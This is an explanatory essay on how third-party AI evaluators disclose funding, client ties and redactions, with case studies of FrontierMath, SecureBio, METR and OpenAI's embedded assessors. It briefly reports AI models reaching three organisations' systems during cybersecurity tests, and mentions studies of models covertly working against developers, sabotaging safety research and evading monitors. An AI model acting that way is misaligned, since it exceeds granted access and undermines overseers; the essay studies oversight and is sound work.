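Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, was bound by such a clause when it published FrontierMath in November 2024, a set of very hard mathematics problems to which more than 60 mathematicians had contributed. OpenAI had paid for the work and could see most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch's first paper did not mention this. The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI as a funder until around 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25%, against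 roughly 2% for earlier models. Epoch added an acknowledgement to the paper the same day.

In January 2025 an online post pointed out that some contributors had not known of OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, conceded the institute should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch then published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see. The account described a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so that Epoch could check scores independently. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they started.

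The clause protected no obvious secret. Competitors could have learned little about o3's release date or OpenAI's training methods from knowing that a developer was paying for mathematics problems. The delay affected the mathematicians, some of whom might have declined to take part, and the readers who took the benchmark to be independent work. A register listing when each client could be named would have exposed the problem before publication, because Epoch could not name its funder until about six weeks after the date of the paper. An evaluator can adopt a rule of publishing nothing that a developer paid for until it can name that developer.

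### Four ways to disclose a confidential client

The simplest approach is to name the developer but not the project. An evaluator that has worked with Anthropic for years can list Anthropic permanently without revealing which model it is currently testing. This works less well for a first engagement, because adding a new name reveals the new relationship. The evaluator and developer can reduce the problem by signing and announcing a general agreement long before there is a model to test.

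**A dated embargo** lets the evaluator name the project once the embargo ends, usually when the model is released. The wait can be short. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI opened a public bounty for flaws in the model on 23 April, two weeks later. But an embargo that depends only on release never ends if the developer abandons the model, so it also needs a final date.

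**Counting clients without naming them** tells readers that the list is incomplete. The invented firm could state that it works for A, B, C and one other developer. In a field this small, that may give the name away. If only five developers build models that need this kind of test, the unnamed client must be one of two:

5 − 3 = 2

A competitor that is one of the two can identify the other with certainty. A count that rises in the first week of May also reveals when the work began. The hypothetical firm could hide the start date by publishing the count once a quarter and including every engagement of the past year, but this would not hide the shortlist.

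**Giving the full list to a third party**, such as a law firm or an auditor, lets someone check it while keeping it private. The third party can confirm that the published list is complete apart from a stated number of embargoed entries, and can ask why a client is still hidden after its embargo date. Of the four methods, only this one tests whether the evaluator is telling the truth. But it costs money, and a third party that also works for developers has its own conflict of interest. Readers still cannot judge whether a hidden client might have influenced a particular report.

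The four fit together well, because each covers a different part of the problem. The invented firm could combine them in its contracts:

> **Naming our clients (invented example)**
>
> We may name you as a client from the day we both sign. We will not name this project, or reveal that an unreleased model exists, until the earliest of these dates: the day you release the model, the day either of us mentions the project in public, or 180 days after our access ends. You may extend the last date once, by up to 90 days. Until we can name the project, we may include it in a quarterly count and give its details to our outside record-keeper, who will keep them confidential. We will not publish work you paid for until we can name you as its funder.

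A developer that has never used an outside evaluator may object to the first sentence. The firm could agree to withhold the developer's name until the project's own date, as long as it counts the developer as a client from the beginning.

### What US bankruptcy courts require

Bankruptcy law offers the strongest precedent for requiring a complete list and checking it. A bankrupt company pays its lawyers and advisers with money that would otherwise go to its creditors, and those advisers often do business with the creditors too. Rule 2014 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure requires each adviser to file a sworn statement of its connections with the company, its creditors and anyone else with an interest in the case, as well as their lawyers and accountants. The statement must also cover connections with the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that supervises bankruptcies.

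The rule requires advisers to disclose all connections, and courts have held that they may not leave out those they consider harmless, because the judge decides which ones matter. AI evaluators, by contrast, often disclose only the conflicts they judge significant. The rule's text does not state a duty to update the disclosure, but courts have inferred one, so an adviser that gains a new connection during a case must report it.

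In 1998 a jury convicted John Gellene, a partner at the law firm Milbank, for swearing to a statement that did not mention his firm represented a major creditor in other matters. He was sentenced to 15 months in prison, and Milbank had to return about $1.9 million in fees.

The best-known dispute over the rule involves the consultancy McKinsey. Jay Alix, who founded the competing advisory firm AlixPartners, accused McKinsey's bankruptcy practice of hiding its ties to creditors and other interested parties in a series of cases. He alleged that McKinsey had described many connections by category without naming the clients, and had failed to report investments held by its in-house fund. McKinsey denied wrongdoing and portrayed Alix as a competitor trying to force it out of the market. In February 2019 McKinsey agreed to pay $15 million to settle with the US Trustee Program over its disclosures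 in three cases, while maintaining that those disclosures had complied with the law. A lower court dismissed Alix's own lawsuit, but a federal appeals court revived it in 2022.

Alix had a clear commercial motive, but the Justice Department had none, so its settlement carries more weight than his allegations. The dispute shows the risk of disclosing the number of clients but not their names. A creditor who learns that an adviser works for "certain lenders" cannot tell whether one of them is on the other side of her claim. Similarly, if an evaluator does not name a client, readers cannot tell whether that client is the main competitor of the company whose model the evaluator criticised.

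The Bankruptcy Code also allows a judge to seal confidential commercial information, so an adviser making a Rule 2014 disclosure can ask to reveal a sensitive name to the court alone. The record-keeper in the invented firm's contract does a similar job but has none of the court's powers. It could not order the firm to return a fee, and could only refuse to confirm that the list was complete.

An AI evaluator needs to search for perhaps a dozen developers and their affiliates, far fewer than the thousands of interested parties an adviser can face in a large bankruptcy.

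### What developers and evaluators disclose now

Readers who want to know which evaluators serve competing developers have to assemble the answer from system cards, survey answers and evaluators' own reports.

A system card shows who tested one model, so anyone who read only one of Anthropic's cards would miss some of the company's evaluators. The Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, reported tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. For Opus 4.7 a few months later, the Future of Life Institute found testing only by the AI Security Institute. The *Claude Fable 5* card cites testing by METR.

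The table below covers eight evaluators and the four developers that hire them most visibly. "Both" means the developer and the evaluator have each named the relationship. "Developer" or "Evaluator" means the relationship is named in that side's documents, though the other side may have mentioned it elsewhere. The dates show when the evidence was current, and June 2026 is the cut-off for the Future of Life Institute's data.

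| Evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Both, Nov 2026 | Developer, Feb 2026 | Developer, June 2026 | Developer, June 2026 |
| Faculty | – | Both, Sept 2026 | – | Developer, June 2026 |
| FAR.AI | Developer, June 2026 | – | – | – |
| Gray Swan | Developer, Sept 2026 | – | – | – |
| Irregular | Both, 2026 | Developer, 2026 | – | Both, 2026 |
| METR | Both, Nov 2026 | Both, Nov 2026 | Evaluator, March 2026 | Evaluator, March 2026 |
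| Scale AI | – | – | – | Developer, June 2026 |
| SecureBio | Both, April 2026 | Developer, Oct 2026 | – | Developer, June 2026 |

Of these 19 relationships, seven appear in both parties' disclosures, ten only in the developer's and two only in the evaluator's. Five of the eight evaluators work for at least two of the four developers. Google also named Dreadnode and Vaultis in the survey, and Meta named Handshake AI, Deloitte and Frontier Design.

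The two relationships that only METR reported come from its assessment of four companies' internal models in February and March 2026. Google and Meta left METR out of their survey answers, probably because the survey asked about tests of a particular model before its release, and METR's assessment was broader. Google also introduced its list of testers with "including", so the list may be incomplete.

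A list of client names can also leave out how much work an evaluator does for each client. Anthropic's survey answer for Opus 4.7 gave the AI Security Institute's subject as cybersecurity, but the system card for the same model also describes the institute's tests of misaligned behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's methods for checking whether models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research. This matters little for a government body, but for a commercial evaluator each extra subject could mean another contract.

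Payments are harder to find than client names. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* states that the firm worked with OpenAI and thanks the company for its commitment to testing, but does not state whether OpenAI paid. In its survey answer, OpenAI listed METR and the British and American government institutes as having no financial ties to it. It put Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio only on its list of testers with no governance ties. This is probably because all three received money, but OpenAI gave no sums. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which tried to break the safeguards of OpenAI's models, are on neither list.

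### How Irregular's clients became known

Irregular has announced some clients itself. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* opens with the news that the firm has started working with Meta. Meta also named Irregular in the survey.

Many readers first learned that Irregular worked for Anthropic from news of a security incident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic attributed this partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular, its evaluation partner, over whether the test systems could reach the internet. That account came from Anthropic, which had an interest in how readers divided the blame.

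Irregular's article on Astra does not mention its work for Anthropic or Meta, but the omission probably did not distort the findings, because the article compares OpenAI's models only with each other. However, a reader has to collect Irregular's clients one article at a time and cannot know when the list is complete. A single dated page listing every client would solve this. It could include a change log like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI published the card on 3 September and had added six dated entries to the log by 29 September, each briefly explaining what was new. A similar log on the client page would also show when the evaluator added each client and how long it had waited to do so.

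### Clients that will not name their evaluators

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with independent organisations for evaluation, but added "we prefer not to disclose their identities". On the same form, it indicated that evaluators could publish without its approval after the model's release. An evaluator that did so would have identified itself, so its name would have stayed private only until it published.

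The company, by then called Z.ai, said in the 2026 survey that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluators of 2025 did the work, and cannot assess their independence without knowing their names. Claims of outside testing deserve little weight when the tester is unnamed.

An evaluator can test an open-weight model without taking the developer on as a client or asking it for anything, because anyone can download and run the model. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment of the model on 8 July. The evaluator's register should still record such work, marked as having no agreement, payment or special access, because readers of the report may otherwise assume that there was a contract.

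Developers already hold much of the information needed to catch omissions. Google said in the survey that it examines each outside tester's independence, including governance ties and commercial dependency, before working with them. If developers and evaluators both sent their lists to the same record-keeper every quarter, the record-keeper could query each relationship that appeared on only one list. For the 19 relationships in the table, that would mean 12 queries, and a single email could settle most of them.

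## Writing the disclosure in an evaluation report

A record-keeper can catch a client that an evaluator left off its list, but most readers will see only the evaluation report. The report's disclosure has a narrower purpose than the client list, and it must state which relationships could have influenced the test and how much of the text the developer could change.

### The conditions in AEF-1

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside tests. SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, helped write the standard and has adopted it for all its model assessments. In its published principles, SecureBio explains how it meets AEF-1 under five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, methods and results, and sensitive information.

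SecureBio makes four commitments on conflicts of interest, covering funding, payment that depends on results, control by developers, and other conflicts. The table lists each one as a question that an evaluator can answer in its report.

| Question | A full answer | A true answer that tells readers little |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer pay? | The sum or a range, what it covered, any free credits, and the developer's share of the evaluator's income | "We received compensation for our time" |
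| Did any funding depend on the results? | The payment terms, and any further work that the two sides are discussing | "Our fee did not depend on our findings", when the developer will decide on the next contract after reading them |
| Could the developer control the work? | Who chose the subject, who approved the team and who had the last word on the text | "We wrote this report independently", when the developer chose the subject |
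| Does the evaluator have other conflicts? | Personal ties, other business and earlier work on the model, with the safeguard for each | "We follow our conflicts of interest policy" |

None of the four commitments mentions work for the developer's competitors. SecureBio presents them only as key examples from the standard, and the last one is broad enough to cover rival clients, but it leaves the evaluator to decide whether a rival client counts as a conflict. A fifth question would remove that discretion by asking which of the developer's competitors the evaluator has worked for in the past year, and whether anyone worked for both the developer and a competitor.

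SecureBio's work shows why readers might want evaluators to disclose their ties to competing developers. Its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compares the model with rivals from Anthropic and Google. According to the *SecureBio* page of an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, SecureBio also helped develop several tests that Anthropic used on that model. Some of the main results in the GPT-5.5 report come from one of those tests, a virology test called VCT.

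The comparison may have been fair despite the overlap. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and does not give them the solutions to its private ones. It also keeps a separate set of tasks that nobody outside the organization sees, and looks for models that do suspiciously worse on those. A sentence naming Anthropic as a partner and referring to these precautions would let readers judge the comparison.

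OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside assessments should disclose: the system tested, its tools and test software, the techniques for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list comes from OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). All five items concern method, so an evaluator could supply them without revealing that the developer provided half its income.

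Evaluators also lack an agreed format. In meeting notes published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), participants thought report templates could be useful, but left open how flexible a template should be, given the range of possible tests, and how much evaluators should share about their methods.

### SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.5 and Astra

In its GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio clearly described the test conditions, including the dates of its access and the fact that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Three specialists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the models.

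The report also explains how one of these conditions affected a result. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, but the older model's score included the filters. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how reliably the new model would refuse such prompts after release. That explanation is more useful than a general warning that test conditions may differ from normal use.

The explanation of what SecureBio left out is thinner. It did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and it said that it was uncertain about the answer. The period from 2 to 9 April contains six weekdays, against the 20 or more that AEF-1 describes as often necessary:

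6 ÷ 20 = 30%

Lack of time may explain the gap, but SecureBio may also have chosen other priorities or agreed with OpenAI to leave the subject out. A reader would respond differently to each explanation. If time was the reason, OpenAI could have prevented the gap by granting access earlier.

In its principles, SecureBio now promises to disclose funding, or the lack of it, in every public report. The summary and results sections of the GPT-5.5 report don't mention payment or conflicts of interest. The promise may be newer than the report, because the principles refer to the report as an earlier example. The omission still matters because OpenAI's survey answers suggest that it paid SecureBio. Evaluators should put a funding disclosure beside the summary, since many readers read no further.

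For GPT-6 Astra, the public record includes the time that OpenAI promised as well as the time that SecureBio received. A disclosure of four business days would have been accurate, but readers might have assumed that both sides had planned a four-day test. The fact that OpenAI had agreed to five shows that SecureBio lost a fifth of its time:

(5 − 4) ÷ 5 = 20%

Four days is a fifth of the 20 in the standard, so most of the shortfall was in the original agreement. An evaluator in this position should also disclose why it lost the day and which tests it dropped as a result, so that readers can tell whether the lost day mattered.

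Both cases show the limits of adopting AEF-1. An evaluator that supports the standard can accept far less time than it recommends and still act consistently with it, as long as the evaluator tells readers. Disclosure then serves much of the purpose that a refusal might have served.

### METR's ties that involve no fee

A METR disclosure limited to payments would be accurate but contain almost nothing, because it would omit METR's free use of models, the offices it shares with AI company staff and some evaluators' close relationships with such staff.

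The details a report should disclose depend on the kind of tie. If the evaluator used models for free, the report should give the estimated value of that use. If the evaluator works in a shared building, the report should say whether staff from the developer under test also work there and where the team discussed its findings. "Some staff have friends at AI companies" is much less informative than "one of the five people who scored the results has a close friend on the developer's safety team, and a colleague repeated her scoring".

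The name of the company also matters, because in a report on four developers, a friendship with someone at one of them could affect how that developer compares with the other three. METR can give the company and the person's role without naming anyone, though in a very small team colleagues will probably guess who it is.

Such disclosures can reduce an evaluator's credibility somewhat. The METR and Redwood Research investigators acknowledged in their report on the Hugging Face incident that they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. Mother Jones quoted this, noted that the team had spent only six days on site, and concluded that the study was not exactly complete. The criticism is fair, but the magazine could make it partly because the investigators had been candid, and a vaguer report might have been received better.

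An evaluator that delegates analysis in this way should also disclose which company's models it used, because they may come from the developer under test or one of its rivals.

### How publication terms limit disclosure

An evaluator can disclose only what its agreement with the developer allows. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, but the two groups had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could also redact sensitive information before publication, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

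METR and Redwood told the public about these terms and said they expected more transparency in future. The disclosure helped, because readers who know that a short summary replaces 61 pages will not mistake it for the full evidence. But under those terms, readers could not learn whether OpenAI had removed a supplier's name or the main evidence for a conclusion.

Evaluators usually distinguish redaction from editorial control. SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording. It shows developers a draft so they can identify confidential business information, but they may not remove results because they are unfavourable. If anything is removed, SecureBio states whether this materially affects its conclusions.

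That last promise is useful, but readers can't check it themselves because only the evaluator and the developer have seen both versions. An evaluator could ask the outside record-keeper who checks its client list to compare the two versions and confirm the statement. The record-keeper would need some technical knowledge and the developer's permission to see the full text.

Evaluators also withhold material on their own initiative, especially in biology, where a detailed report could help someone make a weapon. In the GPT-5.5 report, SecureBio replaced parts of the model's answers with descriptions in square brackets, so readers could see where something was missing and roughly what it was. A report should distinguish removals made for safety from those the developer requested, because only the second kind could protect the developer's reputation.

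A redaction can mislead readers even if every unfavourable sentence stays in. Suppose the invented firm gives developer B's model 40 requests for dangerous help and the model complies with six:

6 ÷ 40 = 15%

B asks the hypothetical firm to remove ten of the requests because they reveal an unannounced product feature. Five of the six failures happen to be among those ten. If the firm drops them and calculates the rate again, the result looks far better:

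(6 − 5) ÷ (40 − 10) = 1 ÷ 30 ≈ 3%

The 3% figure is correct for the 30 published requests, but it leaves out most of the problem. The firm should remove the descriptions of the other ten requests, keep the 15% rate, and state that this rate includes requests it cannot describe. Apollo Research refuses work that would misrepresent its research, and a similar rule should prevent the firm from using the 3% figure.

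### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's four embedded assessors work under different terms. The table draws on OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz and ITPro quote it, and on the assessors' own statements.

| Assessor | Subject | Who sets the limits | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview, and Apollo may suggest names | Two reports, after any redactions |
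| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment of monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and the agreed access | Findings, after any redactions |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the embedded staff and the models, documents and researchers available to them | Findings, with a record of the access requests that OpenAI approved or declined |
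| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Neither side has published much detail | Some findings as the work goes on, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI earlier described independent laboratory work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The November agreements still leave the methods largely to the assessors, but they set the subjects in advance.

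Apollo probably had some influence over what it was asked to assess. According to Apollo Research's listing, on 1 October it published an article on four claims about scheming that a developer should be able to support. In November OpenAI gave Apollo four claims to assess: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An agenda that starts from the evaluator's own research is better than one the developer wrote alone.

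OpenAI can still influence which evidence Apollo uses. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

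The word "merely" leaves room for dispute because evidence of a serious failure will often also contain details of how OpenAI trains or monitors its models. The company may therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold an embarrassing document. Apollo can make such decisions easier to judge by listing each refusal with the reason OpenAI gave, even if it cannot describe the document.

The rule on interviews is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an employee tells an assessor that a team skipped a planned check, Apollo can publish this once OpenAI confirms it in writing. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for a record of the check within the agreed models and dates. If that fails too, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how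 this limits its conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the employee said.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for a rule like this, since employees can be wrong about events outside their own team and a published rumour is hard to correct. But the company whose conduct is at issue decides whether to confirm the account, so Apollo's right to report a refusal is essential. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood had no comparable freedom to disclose redactions, so Apollo's terms are an improvement, at least as written.

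### The criticism and OpenAI's replies

Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what assessors investigate, or let it set different terms for each assessor. It also points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent experimenters should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

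Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, made a similar objection. According to Boise State Public Radio, he wrote that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. His dismissal gives him a reason to judge OpenAI harshly, but he was also its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such access works in practice.

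Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, including those that matter most for the safety claims under review. OpenAI also pointed to its process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Apollo described its pilot as an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. Apollo has an interest in the arrangement continuing, so its optimism also calls for some caution.

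The critics are right that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. Nothing in the replies shows that the assessors can look around as an employee could. The critics' objection to different terms for each assessor is weaker, because a team that studies one training run needs different access from a team that reviews test methods. The differences become a problem when OpenAI or a journalist calls all four assessments "independent" and readers assume they carry equal weight.

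A narrow assessment can still be honest if the report states its limits plainly. METR, for example, should explain near the beginning of its report how the agreed scope differed from its October proposal and which questions it could not answer as a result, because a reader who sees only the findings will not look for a footnote in OpenAI's announcement.

### A weak disclosure and an adequate one

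The invented firm has finished its test of B's model and has to write the disclosure. It could publish this:

> **Disclosure, weak version (invented example)**
>
> Developer B commissioned this assessment and paid us at market rates. We work with several leading AI developers and follow a strict conflict-of-interest policy. B reviewed a draft for confidential information but had no editorial control. The findings and any errors are our own.

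Every sentence in the disclosure is true, and a hurried reader would probably find it reassuring. But readers can't tell from "market rates" how large the fee was or how much the hypothetical firm depends on B. "Several leading AI developers" leaves out that B's competitor A supplies nearly half the firm's income and has six of its staff on site. The sentence about the draft leaves out whether B asked for changes. A firm that earned only 2% of its income from each of several leading developers could publish the same four sentences.

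An adequate version takes more space:

> **Disclosure, adequate version (invented example).** Developer B paid us between $250,000 and $1m for this test, a fixed price that did not depend on our findings, and gave us free use of the model for the test only. Last year B provided 20% of our income and 29% of our developer fees. Two of its competitors are also our clients. Developer A provided 45% of our income and 64% of our developer fees, and Developer C provided 5% and 7%. Six of our staff were working inside A during this test. They took no part in it and could not open the test files. We also excluded two colleagues who own shares in B and one whose partner works there. Our head of research supervises both this team and the team at A. She approved this report, and she has not seen A's confidential material. B chose the subject of the test and we chose the methods. We had the model from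 16 March to 10 April, as B had agreed. B declined to let us search its training data, so we do not know whether the model had already seen our questions. If it had, our results overstate its abilities. A colleague who did not run the test reviewed the draft, as did an outside expert who receives no money from B. B then asked us to remove seven passages. We removed five that described how it trains its models. We kept the other two because they contained poor results and no confidential information. The removals do not change our conclusions, but they prevent readers from checking our explanation of why the model failed some tests. We also withheld the wording of 12 questions that could help someone cause harm. We are discussing another test with B but have not signed a contract.

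The invented firm does not claim that these measures solve every problem. Its head of research still oversees work for two competitors, and the firm still wants more business from B. A reader may decide that a firm so dependent on A should not have tested B at all, and can use the figures in the disclosure to argue this.

B might object to the sentence about the two requests the firm refused, since it makes B look as if it tried to hide something. B may have had an innocent reason, such as mistakenly believing that the results revealed a product feature. The firm could let B add a short explanation, but it should not drop the number, because refused requests also show how a developer uses its right to review. The original contract therefore has to give the firm the right to publish the review procedure as well as the fee.

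The firm also has to consider its staff's privacy. In a team of 30, outsiders may be able to guess who has a partner at B. The phrase "three colleagues with financial or family ties to B" would protect them better and leave out little information, as long as none of the three worked on the test.

A developer that summarises the findings in its system card may leave the disclosure out. When the results are suitable for publication, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that its findings do not appear out of context. The invented firm could also require B to print one sentence wherever it cites the test: "B paid for this test, the evaluator also works for B's competitors, and B removed five passages from the report."

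If one of the hypothetical firm's testers took a job at B two months after publication, the disclosure would still be accurate for the day it appeared, but readers would want to know about the move. SecureBio publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its opinion, and it plans a dated log of changes to its principles. Evaluators could similarly add dated notes to their disclosures when the facts change, at least for the first year.

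### A five-minute check

Readers can check a disclosure without technical knowledge, mainly by searching the report for words such as "paid", "funding", "access" and "redact". The evaluator's website may show whether it also works for the developer's competitors. Apollo Research, for instance, lists its contributions to developers' system cards with the developer, date and subject, so a reader can see whether it tested a competitor's model in the same months.

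The questions below assume that the report names the evaluator and the model. A missing answer is not evidence of bias, since contracts sometimes require evaluators to leave things out. But a reader who finds nothing about payment, rival clients or removed material should give the conclusion little more weight than the developer's own account of its model. SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report would get a mixed result. Its dates of access and untested areas are easy to find, but its summary and results sections don't mention payment or work for rivals.

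| Time | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Who paid, and roughly how much? | "Compensated", with no figure or range |
| 45 seconds | Which of the developer's competitors are also clients? | "Several leading developers", with no names |
| 30 seconds | Do any testers or managers have personal ties to the developer or its rivals? | A policy, but no word on whether anyone had to step aside |
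| 45 seconds | How long did the evaluator have the model, and how long had the developer promised? | Fewer than 20 business days and no comment on the effect |
| 45 seconds | Who chose the subject, the team and the employees available for interview? | "Collaboration", with no division of roles |
| 45 seconds | What did the developer remove or refuse to provide, and may the evaluator discuss it? | "Reviewed for confidentiality", with no count or effect |
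| 30 seconds | How do the gaps affect the conclusions? | A list of limitations beside a summary that ignores them |
| 30 seconds | Does the evaluator expect more work or access from this developer? | No mention of a next phase that either side has announced |

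## Does disclosure reduce bias? The evidence

A reader who gets full answers to the questions in the five-minute check will know a lot about an evaluator's ties but may not judge the model more accurately. Disclosure could help in three ways. Evaluators might take more care if they know readers will see a conflict, readers might correct for the conflict, and evaluators might avoid conflicts they would have to report. Researchers have studied all three effects, mostly with coin jars, dot-counting games and medical papers, and the results differ sharply.

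Disclosure of payments would matter much less if payment had no influence on findings, so the evidence on sponsorship comes first.

### Does it matter who pays?

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues (2017), in the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the independent studies had reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the sponsored ones would have:

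50% × 1.34 = 67%

This doesn't prove that payment caused the difference, because companies may pay for trials mainly when they already expect good results. But Lundh and colleagues also found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies, and better drugs would not explain that. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment), so a reader who checked only the methods would have had no reason to distrust them.

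*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a smaller study, shows the gap between results and conclusions more starkly. It covers 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. In 22 of them, at least one author had ties to the food industry. Of those 22, 18 reached favourable conclusions, but only four had clearly favourable results. Only one of the nine reviews without such ties reached a favourable conclusion. The sample is small, and the industry may have worked with scientists who already liked its products. But a scientist's prior opinion is also a source of bias, and in these reviews the bias seems to have affected the interpretation more than the data.

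Thirteen of the 31 reviews had authors with undisclosed conflicts of interest. Drug research articles, by contrast, often name the sponsor, which lets reviewers sort the studies by funding. Disclosure evidently did not remove the difference Lundh and colleagues measured, although the difference might have been larger if sponsors had stayed secret.

### What advisers do when they have to disclose

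Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) reports the best-known experiment on whether disclosure makes advice more honest. Students acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and wrote down their own guess.

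The experimenters paid every estimator for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy too, and paid the others more if the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators with a conflicted adviser saw a notice in large bold type explaining how the adviser earned money, while others saw no notice. The table gives the results for 147 students from Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which shares the paper's title. The jars held $18.16 on average.

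| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

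Disclosure more than doubled conflicted advisers' exaggeration. The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right only by coincidence, because students tended to undervalue the jars and inflated advice pulled the average towards the truth. Individual guesses were further off, and estimators with a disclosed conflict earned the least, though the difference in pay from the undisclosed group narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

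Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect readers to apply, or they may feel that disclosure gives them permission to mislead. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports strong evidence for the permission explanation, because participants thought it less unethical to give misleading advice after a disclosure. It reports mixed evidence for exaggeration. Many of the advisers who changed their advice made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they feared readers would see through it.

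The coin-jar result also held in a more realistic task. Cain's dissertation describes a version with 261 people in which advisers suggested prices for four houses in Pittsburgh that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each adviser worked with the same partner for four rounds and so had a reputation to protect. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high guesses suggested $236,137 when they did not disclose the conflict and $255,394 when they did, a difference of about $19,000.

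Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same pattern with 97 pairs of people and a grid of 900 dots, 409 of them filled. Advisers who knew the number overstated it by an average of 29 without disclosure and 92 with it.

Other experiments are more encouraging. Loewenstein and colleagues cite one in which the power to punish biased advisers seemed to help, and another in which many rounds of feedback seemed to teach readers how to react. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, but argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but his argument fits AI testing, where a biased report would rarely contain an obvious lie and readers seldom learn whether an evaluator missed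 a dangerous ability.

Competition might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations at stake. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This offers little reassurance about AI evaluators, because those advisers compete for the people who rely on their advice, while evaluators compete for developers' business and access.

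### Whether readers correct for the conflict

To correct for a conflict, readers have to judge how much it changed the advice. In the coin-jar experiment, conflicted advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 when they had to disclose:

24.16 − 20.16 = $4.00

The gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew only from $5.17 to $7.64, and the increase was not statistically significant. In the house-price version, estimators discounted the advice significantly but still earned less when they knew about the conflict.

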